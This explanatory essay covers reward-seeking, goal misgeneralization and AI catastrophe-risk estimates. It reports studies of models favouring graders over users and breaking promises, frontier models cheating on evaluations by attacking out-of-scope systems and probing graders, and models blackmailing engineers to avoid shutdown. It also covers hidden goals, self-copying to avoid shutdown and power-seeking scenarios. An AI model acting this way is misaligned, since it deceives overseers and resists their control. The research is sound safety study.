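A farm controller that understands barometers has no reason to hold up the needle, and a CoinRun agent that knew the coin was the source of reward would stop for it anywhere in the level. These examples offer hope that as AI systems learn more about cause and effect, they will stop relying on proxies that merely accompany the reward. The progress that makes them more capable would then also correct their goals.

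If this is right, systematic mistakes should shrink as models improve.

### Consistent and inconsistent mistakes

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI fails by consistently pursuing a wrong goal or by behaving erratically. They gave models the same tasks many times, usually at least 30, and split the average error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

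Bias is how far an AI's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how much its answers differ from each other. Suppose the right answer is 10. An AI that always answers 13 has a squared error of 9, all of it bias. An AI that answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half has the same average squared error, but its average answer is right, so all of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first AI and 1 for the second.

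They applied versions of this formula to science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models included Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the openly available Qwen3 family. The longer a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, which might explain part of this, but longer attempts at the same question were also much more incoherent than shorter ones, though about as accurate.

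Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors at every level of difficulty. Variance made up a smaller share of their error on easy questions but tended to make up a larger share on the hardest ones, though that trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks to imitate, step by step, a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, so they learned which point to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it consistently.

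Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI's failures at complex tasks are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This partly supports the hopeful answer. But variance can make up a growing share of a model's error even as the model becomes less erratic. If scaling up a model cuts its squared bias from 50 to 2 and its variance from 50 to 8, its error-incoherence (the share of error due to variance) rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

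Inconsistent errors are also easier to correct. Averaging the answers from ten attempts cuts variance to about a tenth and leaves bias unchanged. This works for exam questions, but it can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting the wrong files.

The study did not measure causal knowledge, and a model's size is only a rough substitute for it. The study's tasks also had reliable right answers. Hägele and colleagues worry that where the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias would come to dominate as models improve and their other errors shrink. Nor could the tasks have exposed an AI whose only goal was a high score. With a reliable answer key, such an AI would try to answer correctly, and it would fail as erratically as any other when it didn't know the answer.

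### Knowing what causes the reward

Suppose the farm's engineers use a rain gauge to decide which days count as dry. Air pressure affects storms, storms fill the gauge, and the gauge determines the controller's reward. A controller that understands this chain will leave the barometer alone, because holding up the needle still earns a reward on only 72.5 percent of days. Its better causal knowledge lets it find a manipulation that works, which is to cover the gauge and earn a reward every day.

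For a language model, the gauge is the grader, the automated process that scores its responses in training. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behavior depends on what it believes the grader rewards. Ordinary tests can't measure this, because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior.

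The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one programming style and users prefer the opposite. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy adopts the style that the grader rewards in its own documents, the model is putting the grader's preferences ahead of the users'. The documents never described how AI models behaved, so a model could not simply imitate behavior it had read about.

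The two parties' preferences have to conflict. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models often inferred that others shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please users.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models they had trained to please a known party. It usually identified the right party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which slightly favored the grader on three of four tests. That model seemed to have learned its role least well.

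The researchers then examined four stages of a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. As training continued, the model increasingly favored the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. Its choices among the other three changed comparatively little. The trend toward the grader was clear on some programming tests and uncertain on others.

In another experiment, on honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, then choose between keeping its promise and completing the task. The documents stated either that the grader rewards completing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or the reverse.

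| Stage of training | Broken promises if the grader rewards completing the task | Broken promises if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late model was more honest than the other model when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Further training had made its honesty depend on what it believed the grader rewarded. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed a similar pattern.

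Højmark and colleagues checked whether a later model simply absorbs the documents better, along with several other explanations, and found that none adequately accounted for the results. The small changes in conflicts that didn't involve the grader also count against the absorption explanation. But the effect may not be general. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find it. The two training runs differ in too many ways to tell why the results differed.

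The o3 result is some of the best evidence that an AI can have a model of what its own reward depends on. The late model had beliefs about this and acted on them, since changing the beliefs changed its behavior. Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic experiment on Claude Fable 5, in which suppressing the model's internal representation of the grader changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training.

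Reward-seeking is harder to train away than ordinary goal misgeneralization. Engineers can teach a CoinRun agent to pursue the coin by moving the coin in a few levels. They can't separate the grader's approval from the reward in the same way, because the grader's judgment is the reward. An agent that seeks reward earns as much as one with the intended goal when the grader is right, and more when the grader is wrong.

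### Which habits training spreads

Training can also strengthen a habit that does nothing to earn reward, even if the AI knows that it does nothing. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived a formula for how this happens. Let s be how strongly a response displays some trait, such as deference to the user, and let T be the average of s over the model's responses. Let ω be the probability of a response after a training step divided by its probability before. If a response's trait score does not itself change, then

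change in T = Cov(ω, s),

where Cov is the covariance, which is positive when responses with a high s tend to have a high ω. Biologists know this as part of the Price equation, which describes how natural selection changes a population. A trait spreads if it is common among the responses that training makes more likely, whether or not it is what earned them their reward.

To test the formula, Soubki and colleagues trained a small language model on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each problem came with a suggested answer from a user, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The share of suggestions that were correct varied across runs, from 10 to 90 percent. The formula closely tracked the change in how much the model was swayed by wrong suggestions.

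Suppose a model follows the suggestion in 20 percent of its responses, and suggestions are right 90 percent of the time. When the model works out the answer itself, it is right half the time. If a training step makes each correct response 10 percent more likely relative to each wrong one, the share of responses that follow the suggestion rises to 20.6 percent. Over many steps, the model becomes much more deferential. But if it were right 99 percent of the time when working alone, the same step would lower the share to 19.9 percent.

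Greater ability can therefore lead a model to stop relying on a proxy, as the hopeful answer predicts, when doing the task properly earns more reward. But it does not protect against a flaw in the grader. If the grader scores flattery above accuracy, flattery still earns more reward, however good the model is at arithmetic.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy mathematical model, in which sufficiently varied training can make reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start.

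For example, suppose training has 1,000 rounds, and a strategy becomes 1 percent more common, relative to the alternatives, in each round where it helps. Reward-seeking helps in every round but starts out 1,000 times rarer than each trick that works in only one environment.

| Number of environments | Rounds in which each trick helps | Reward-seeking compared with each trick after training |
|---|---|---|
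| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 times rarer |
| 10 | 100 | About 8 times as common |
| 100 | 10 | About 19 times as common |

This result only partly supports using more varied data to cure proxies. Variety eliminates narrow tricks like running to the end of the level, but it also favors a much more general proxy. Trying to do what the user wants is a general strategy too, and variety favors it just as much wherever the grader is accurate. Which strategy wins should depend on which was more common at the start and how often the grader rewards something its makers didn't want.

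### What cheating rates can show

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all the leading models the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested on cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat without being prompted to. AISI counted a model as cheating if it went outside the permitted scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. The models searched online for solutions, attacked systems outside the target and probed the evaluation software for answers. If causal knowledge made AI systems follow their instructions more faithfully, the most capable ones might cheat least, but probing the evaluation software itself uses some knowledge of what the score depends on.

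A difference in cheating rates between two models doesn't show which one knows more about causes, because their makers also trained them differently. AISI, quoted in The Decoder, found that cheating is "substantially shaped by the specifics of the techniques used to train the model", and not just by capability. Highly capable models can still cheat often. Højmark and colleagues note that GPT-5.6 Sol, one such model, had the highest cheating rate METR had detected in any public model on one of its standard test setups.

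A low cheating rate is also ambiguous. The agent may have missed the loophole, in which case more causal knowledge could make it cheat more, or it may have noticed the loophole but suspected that someone was watching. A low rate is reassuring only if the agent would leave the loophole alone even when sure nobody would find out. Some cheating may also go undetected. AISI treats its cheating rates as lower bounds because the AI system that reviews the agents' work may miss cases.

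*GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next* reproduces an exchange in which an OpenAI employee who posts as roon agreed that low rates of cheating are not the same as alignment, and expected such measures to "break discontinuously". He still thought that Astra was in some real sense more aligned than OpenAI's Sol model.

Researchers could learn more from cheating rates by using Højmark and colleagues' method to give two copies of one model opposite beliefs about whether the grader penalizes cheating. If both copies rarely cheated, the belief that cheating is penalized would be a poor explanation for the low rates.

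### Teaching the reasons

Developers can also try to teach an AI which feature of a good action made it good. Examples alone often don't show this. If an AI declines to read an employee's private email, it might be following a rule about email, respecting privacy or obeying company policy. All three would lead to the same action here but to different actions in some other situations, as with the coin and the end of the level. Developers can indicate which one matters by stating the reason.

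In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated this approach at Anthropic. They used fictional dilemmas in which earlier models had sometimes behaved very badly, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on good responses to one such test reduced the blackmail rate from 22 to 15 percent, according to Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*. When the responses also included ethical deliberation, the rate fell to 3 percent.

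More surprisingly, the model improved when trained on data that hardly resembled the test, in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the AI only gave advice. Clauday reports that 3 million tokens of this advice worked as well as 85 million tokens that closely imitated the test. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on cases like the test improved the model's score there but not on separate audits. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow also helped, as did stories about AIs that behave well.

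According to Anthropic's summary, quoted in skybrian-links' *Teaching Claude why*, no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail on this evaluation, while Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of cases. A perfect score on a well-known test is less convincing now that models can often recognize tests, but the better results on separate audits are harder to dismiss.

These experiments don't show that teaching an AI reasons would stop reward-seeking. *How Anthropic aligns its models* reports that the blackmail came from the model's initial training on text, not from faulty rewards in later reinforcement learning. Given the same lessons, an AI that wanted to please its grader might learn only that graders like ethical deliberation. Højmark and colleagues cite earlier work in which alignment training generalized significantly worse when the model was more aware of its graders.

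### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio's Scientist AI, which Worden drew on for his veto system, is a proposal to give an AI causal knowledge without giving it any aim that the knowledge could serve. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* that an AI can predict what agents will do, and what their actions will cause, without being an agent itself. Marklund and colleagues' result about limited optimization concerned how hard an AI should pursue a proxy, whereas this design is meant to give the predictor no goal to pursue.

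The predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true, given some context. It learns from text, most of which is recorded in its training data as claims that someone made. For example, if a website states that falling barometers cause storms, the predictor learns that the website made this claim. It must estimate whether the claim is true as part of explaining why someone made it. Bengio and colleagues intend this to stop the predictor from imitating people, including their wishes and deceptions.

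A strict training rule also forbids engineers to select or reward a predictor for what happens after they release its predictions. Suppose a storm forecast would lead farmers to cover their hay. The predictor may estimate this effect by treating the release of the forecast as an intervention. But the engineers may not prefer one version of the predictor because its forecasts led to better harvests. Nor may they prefer it because its forecasts came true, since selecting for accuracy can favor programs that make the world easier to predict, as in Krueger and colleagues' guessing game.

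Separate software decides what to do with the predictions. Before releasing an answer, it asks the predictor how much the release would raise the odds of specified harms, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. This guardrail depends on the predictor it is guarding, so a predictor that underestimated the harm could get dangerous answers through. Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the chance that training produces a predictor of this kind:

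probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

They group all possible predictors by performance on the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group before training. C is the largest factor by which training can multiply a group's share of dangerous predictors. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million.

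Whether the result is reassuring depends on how small R and C are. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because serious harm would require the predictor to underestimate danger in a coordinated way across many questions. For example, if a harmful plan had to pass 20 checks and the predictor had an independent 10 percent chance of wrongly approving each one, the plan would pass them all with probability 10⁻²⁰. But if all 20 mistakes came from a single gap in the predictor's causal knowledge, the probability could be as high as 10 percent. Bengio and colleagues also expect C to be small because nothing in training rewards dangerous predictors for their effects. The theorem, however, assumes that training does not concentrate on dangerous predictors by accident.

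The guarantee also measures danger by what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the training data, so it doesn't protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. It doesn't cover deliberate misuse or unintentional errors caused by too little data or computing power. Bengio and colleagues specify what the system that labels claims must achieve, but they don't provide a finished algorithm for it.

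They also don't cover the safety of agents that people build around the predictor. Richens and Everitt's work implies that an accurate causal model can serve many different goals, so someone could connect the predictor to a simple program that repeatedly queries it for the action most likely to achieve some aim and then takes that action. The guardrail would restrain this agent only if its builder kept the guardrail and the predictor forecast the harm.

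## Which reading should change a probability estimate, and by how much?

AI's lack of a causal model could delay dangerous AI, but it could also make the AI's goals harder to get right. The delay would lower an estimate of the probability of catastrophe, while the difficulty with goals would raise it. Which effect matters more depends on what the estimate is about, especially whether it is for catastrophe by a particular date.

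### Six steps to a catastrophe

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke one such estimate into six steps, all of which have to happen by 2070, and gave each step a probability conditional on the earlier ones having happened. Carlsmith, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, first made the figures public in 2021, so they are a historical example and not a current forecast.

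| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build highly capable AI that plans and understands power | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build it | 0.80 |
| 3. Building versions that won't seek power against people's wishes is much harder than building versions that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion in damage | 0.65 |
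| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 0.40 |
| 6. That loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 |

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 = 0.051,

or about 5 percent. In May 2022, Carlsmith raised it to more than 10 percent without giving new figures for the steps. Modest changes are enough to do this. Raising steps 3, 4 and 5 by a quarter each gives 10.0 percent. When Carlsmith tried low and high figures for every step, the total ranged from about 1 to about 40 percent, and he admitted that his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent partly with his mood.

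In a November 2025 post about taking a job at Anthropic, Carlsmith wrote that the technology AI companies are building has a "double-digit" probability of destroying humanity's entire future. That statement has no deadline, so one can't compare it directly with the figures for 2070.

### The AI that the estimate covers

The six steps concern AI that outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as hacking, scientific research or persuasion. The AI must also plan, which Carlsmith describes as using a model of how actions cause outcomes to choose actions that serve its objectives. And that model must be good enough to represent "the causal upshot of gaining and maintaining different forms of power". Such an AI could predict about as well as a person what would happen if it got more computing power or tried to stop people from turning it off. The Go-playing program AlphaGo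 plans, but it doesn't qualify because its model covers only the Go board.

Carlsmith's 5 percent estimate therefore does not cover an AI without a causal model of power. Finding that all current AI lacks such a model would not show that 5 percent was too high for the kind of AI he had in mind. It would mainly be evidence about how soon anyone could build that kind.

The four things people mean by "lacks a causal model" affect the estimate differently. The absence of an explicit causal graph makes no difference, because Carlsmith sets no conditions on how an AI stores its knowledge. The AI only has to behave enough like a planner for people to predict its behavior by treating it as one. If AI had no causal knowledge at all, step 1 would be a long way off. Patchy knowledge delays step 1 only if the gaps include facts about people, power and shutdown, so an AI that couldn't repair a greenhouse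 could still qualify.

An AI that understands the world but not what its own reward depends on qualifies fully. Its defect affects step 3, because it is a reason to expect unintended goals. Carlsmith's reasons for his step 3 estimate are close to the warning reading. He expected proxies to make an AI's objectives harder to control, and people's poor understanding of the systems to add to the difficulty. He kept the estimate at 0.40 partly because he expected ordinary testing to reveal many problems before release. That expectation is too optimistic if the tests, like CoinRun's training levels, never include cases where the proxy and the intended goal call for different behavior.

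The 5 percent also excludes some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his steps, including by AI that falls short of his definition. But he leaves out people who use AI to take power for themselves, and AI that causes a catastrophe without seeking power. He thinks the latter is less likely because such an AI can do only as much harm as its existing power allows, and it won't resist being stopped. This argument works well for a badly confused household robot, but less well for an AI that already controls missiles or power grids.

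### Changing one step at a time

Suppose someone halves the probability of step 1 because of the reassuring reading, and raises the probability of step 3 from 0.40 to 0.60 because of the warning reading. Both changes are illustrative, and nobody has measured either one.

| Change | Catastrophe by 2070 | Catastrophe by 2070 if step 1 comes true |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.1% | 7.9% |
| Halve step 1 | 2.6% | 7.9% |
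| Raise step 3 to 0.60 | 7.7% | 11.9% |
| Both | 3.9% | 11.9% |

Someone who accepted both readings would lower the estimate for 2070, but only because the reassuring change is larger with these numbers. If step 3 doubled to 0.80, the two changes would cancel out.

Either change should be smaller if we doubt the critique itself. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that AI's lack of a causal model is serious enough to halve the probability of step 1, and a 70 percent chance that it makes no difference. The probability of step 1 then falls from 0.65 to about 0.55, and the total falls from 5.1 to 4.4 percent.

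The reassuring reading gives mixed support for lowering the estimate for step 2 as well. Carlsmith gave a 20 percent chance that there would be no strong incentive to build this kind of AI, mainly because specialized systems might do the work without planning or understanding power. Fusion controllers and protein predictors support this possibility, while the theorems about adaptable agents count against it. The reassuring reading also implies an incentive to build this kind of AI, because the more a missing causal model limits what an AI can do, the more a company stands to gain by supplying one.

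### Estimates with a date and without one

The last column of the table gives the probability of catastrophe by 2070 assuming people can build the kind of AI in question by then, so halving step 1 doesn't change it. Someone who says "10 percent by 2070" therefore has more reason to change the number on learning that today's AI lacks a causal model than someone who says "10 percent if we build such AI", who has little. Carlsmith notes that his own figure would be higher if he chose a later date or assumed that someone develops sufficiently advanced AI.

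How much the dated estimate should fall depends on how long the limit lasts. Suppose that AI cannot become dangerous without a causal model, and that researchers have a 10 percent chance each year of overcoming this limit. The probability that they have overcome it after n years is 1 − 0.9ⁿ.

| Years from now | Probability that the limit is gone |
|---|---|
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 44 | 99% |

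Under these assumptions, the reassuring reading would justify cutting an estimate for the next five years by more than half, but it would hardly change an estimate for 2070, 44 years from now. The limit would have an even chance of lasting until then if the yearly chance of overcoming it were about 1.6 percent. That looks low for a problem that companies are spending heavily to solve and that current agents already partly get around by running experiments. So halving step 1 is probably too large a change for an estimate that runs to 2070.

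A delay can still lower the risk if people use the time well. If safety research during the delay cut step 3 from 0.40 to 0.30, the probability of catastrophe given advanced AI would fall from 7.9 to 5.9 percent. Similarly, Carlsmith supports deliberate restraints on AI development largely because they give people time to learn how to make advanced AI safe. But he also says that, unless the problem is easy, the best hope is for AI systems to do much of that research quickly. Lacking a causal model would hold back those systems too, so each year of delay would improve safety less than a year of a pause that left people with capable AI assistants.

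### Why risk may peak at middling causal knowledge

So far, the reassuring reading has affected one step and the warning reading another. Both steps may change together as a single AI learns more about causes, because its power to do harm rises while its chance of having the wrong goal may fall.

Let k stand for an AI's causal knowledge, on an invented scale from 0 to 1. Suppose that the chance that an AI with a wrong goal could bring about a catastrophe rises in proportion to k, from 0 to 20 percent. An AI with no causal knowledge is certain to have a wrong goal. With full causal knowledge, the chance of a wrong goal may have fallen to 0, fallen to 60 percent, or not fallen at all. If it falls in a straight line, the risks are as follows:

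| Causal knowledge k | Risk if the chance of a wrong goal falls to 0 | Risk if it falls to 60% | Risk if it stays at 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 5% | 8% | 10% |
| 0.75 | 3.8% | 10.5% | 15% |
| 1 | 0% | 12% | 20% |

When the chance of a wrong goal falls to 0, the risk is highest for an AI that knows about half of what there is to know. Such an AI has enough understanding to be dangerous but not enough to want the right thing. When the chance falls only to 60 percent, there is no peak, and every gain in knowledge adds to the risk. In general, if a share c of the wrong goals disappears by the time knowledge is complete, the risk is

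0.2 × k × (1 − ck),

which is highest at k = 1/(2c). This is below 1 only if c is more than one half. Better causal knowledge would have to correct most wrong goals before it started to make AI safer.

The shape also depends on how quickly power rises with causal knowledge. Taking control from people probably requires several abilities, so a little causal knowledge may give an AI system hardly any of that power. If power rises with the square of k, the peak in the first column moves from 0.5 to about 0.67. AI systems would then need more causal knowledge before further increases made them safer.

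Pearl's fear that general AI would escape control fits the rising part of such a curve, and Marcus's hope that better models of the world will make AI trustworthy fits the falling part. Nobody knows where current systems are on the curve, or whether it falls at all. The o3 results suggest that learning what the reward depends on does not by itself correct an AI's goals. Anthropic corrected some bad behavior by teaching its models values, not just facts about cause and effect.

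### Counting the critique twice

If you halve step 1 of Carlsmith's estimate because AI lacks a causal model, it is a mistake to also halve step 5 because such an AI would fail to take over the world. Step 5 assumes that someone has built AI that does understand the causal effects of gaining power, and the change to step 1 already accounts for that AI being less likely to exist. Halving both steps would wrongly bring Carlsmith's total down to 1.3 percent.

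The same mistake can raise an estimate. An AI that knows nothing about causes may behave very strangely, but that is not a reason to raise the estimate for step 3, which also concerns AI with a good model of power. Only the part of the warning reading that applies to such AI should affect that estimate, mainly the possibility that an AI understands the world and still pursues a proxy.

An estimate may also account for the critique already. Carlsmith wrote that the AI systems of the time seemed to lack planning, an understanding of power, or both. His 0.65 for step 1 was a guess at the probability that this would change by 2070. Halving that figure because current AI lacks a causal model would count the same limitation twice. Only evidence that the gap was wider or harder to close than Carlsmith thought would justify lowering it. Most of the evidence since 2021 suggests the opposite, because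 language models now plan, run experiments and sometimes overcome misleading correlations.

Splitting an estimate into more steps also tends to lower the total, because people are often reluctant to give any step a very high probability. To check for this bias, Carlsmith also made a three-step estimate, with probabilities of 65, 35 and 20 percent. The result was 4.6 percent, close to his original, though by then he was used to thinking in terms of six steps. Adding a seventh step, "AI acquires a causal model", would also count the critique twice, because step 1 already includes it.

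*Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* argues that Carlsmith's framing may bias people toward low estimates. Carlsmith asks how the world might arrive at a catastrophe, and Eli would rather ask how it might arrive at a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If reaching that state took five successes, each with a probability of 90 percent given the earlier ones, the chance of reaching it would be only 59 percent. The other 41 percent is not the probability of catastrophe, because the world could fail to reach lasting safety without suffering one. But multiplying probabilities can make either outcome look unlikely, depending on which one a person divides into steps.

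### What expert surveys asked

An easier way to get a number is to ask experts, but recent surveys asked about very different outcomes.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, describes the usual baseline, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. One question was about the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience of an event at Harvard answered a slightly different version.

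For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks, such as false information, power centralization and dangerous AI capabilities. The experts answered in three rounds and could revise their ratings after seeing one another's reasons. For the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), AI experts, practiced forecasters and members of the public made predictions in May and June 2026. Some of these predictions assumed slow or rapid AI progress up to 2030.

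| Survey | Outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no date given | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* | Much the same | Median about 50% before the event |
| Saeri and colleagues | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable social harm, by 2030 | Above 10% for 18 of 24 risks, if no new safeguards are added |
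| Forecasting Research Institute | AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of people, by 2100 | Median expert: 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median expert: 62% |

Saeri and colleagues set their threshold for a catastrophe far below extinction, although their figures look the most alarming. Hurricane Katrina did about $160 billion in damage, more than their financial threshold. They point out that forecasting tournaments with a threshold of 800 million deaths produced estimates of only 0.01 to 0.35 percent for the same year. They also warn against combining the 24 risks. If 18 risks each had a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85 percent if the risks were independent, but 10 percent if the same underlying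 event would trigger all of them. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask respondents which case is closer to the truth.

Estimates also depend on who gives them. The Harvard audience chose to attend an event about existential risk, and Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI are "heavily selected" for being concerned about it. Selection can also lower estimates. Field (2025) found in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* that many AI experts, though highly skilled in machine learning, had limited exposure to the central ideas of AI safety. A low estimate from someone who has never considered an AI that resists shutdown is weak evidence that such an AI is unlikely.

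Small changes in wording can matter more than either kind of selection. In an earlier survey that Carlsmith cites, the median expert gave at least a 30 percent chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2066. For the full automation of labor by the same year, the median answer was 3 or 10 percent, depending on how the researchers asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) finds that such framing effects are common in expert surveys. It also reports that the median date for human-level AI moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

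Some recent surveys measured concern instead of probability. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favored slowing or stopping development of the most advanced AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* draws on thousands of written answers and concludes that researchers mostly worry about more immediate problems than extinction. These findings are compatible, because a researcher might worry most about misinformation, put the risk of extinction at 5 percent, and consider that enough reason to slow down.

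*Safety Takes a Back Seat*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports another survey, in which 61 percent of 111 national security experts thought the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to pursue US leadership in AI. That result depends on each person's tolerance for risk as well as their estimate of it. Someone with a threshold of 1 percent and someone with a threshold of 30 percent could give the same answer.

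None of the questions above mentions causal models, so the closest thing to a test of the reassuring reading is the comparison between slow and rapid progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. A forecaster who accepts the median experts' figures for 2100, and treats these scenarios as equally likely and the only possibilities, would put the overall risk at 6 percent. If the reassuring reading leads the forecaster to give rapid progress only a 25 percent chance, the risk falls to 4 percent. Even certainty that progress will be slow leaves it at 2 percent.

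### Accidents as evidence about extinction

An AI that misunderstands causes will probably have accidents, but raising an estimate of extinction after each one would usually be an overreaction. In the Forecasting Research Institute results, the median expert gave a 62 percent chance to a harmful AI event by 2050, but only a 5 percent chance to a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by then, even with rapid progress. Forecasters most often expected the smaller event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks.

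Suppose a forecaster holds both of these probabilities and learns only that some harmful event of this size will happen. Any catastrophe would also count as such an event, so the probability of catastrophe rises to

0.05 / 0.62 = 0.081,

or about 8 percent. The increase is small because the forecaster already expected accidents in most futures, including those that turn out fine. A stranger event could justify a larger change. If an AI spent weeks copying itself to new computers to avoid shutdown, that would be much better evidence for Carlsmith's later steps than a software error that blacked out a city.

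Accidents can also make a catastrophe less likely. Carlsmith expected increasingly severe failures to lead to recalls, laws and international agreements, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. This was one reason he gave step 4 a probability of only 0.65. He gave step 5 only 0.40, even though it assumes that AI has already done more than $1 trillion in damage. Some of the Institute's forecasters also expected warning events to lead to protective rules before a catastrophe could kill a tenth of humanity.

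This kind of correction takes time, and Carlsmith thought it could fail if AI improved very quickly. It also depends on people seeing the failures. An AI with large gaps in its causal knowledge will often make visible mistakes, but one that understands its situation better may hide its goals. A drop in accidents is therefore as ambiguous as a low cheating rate.
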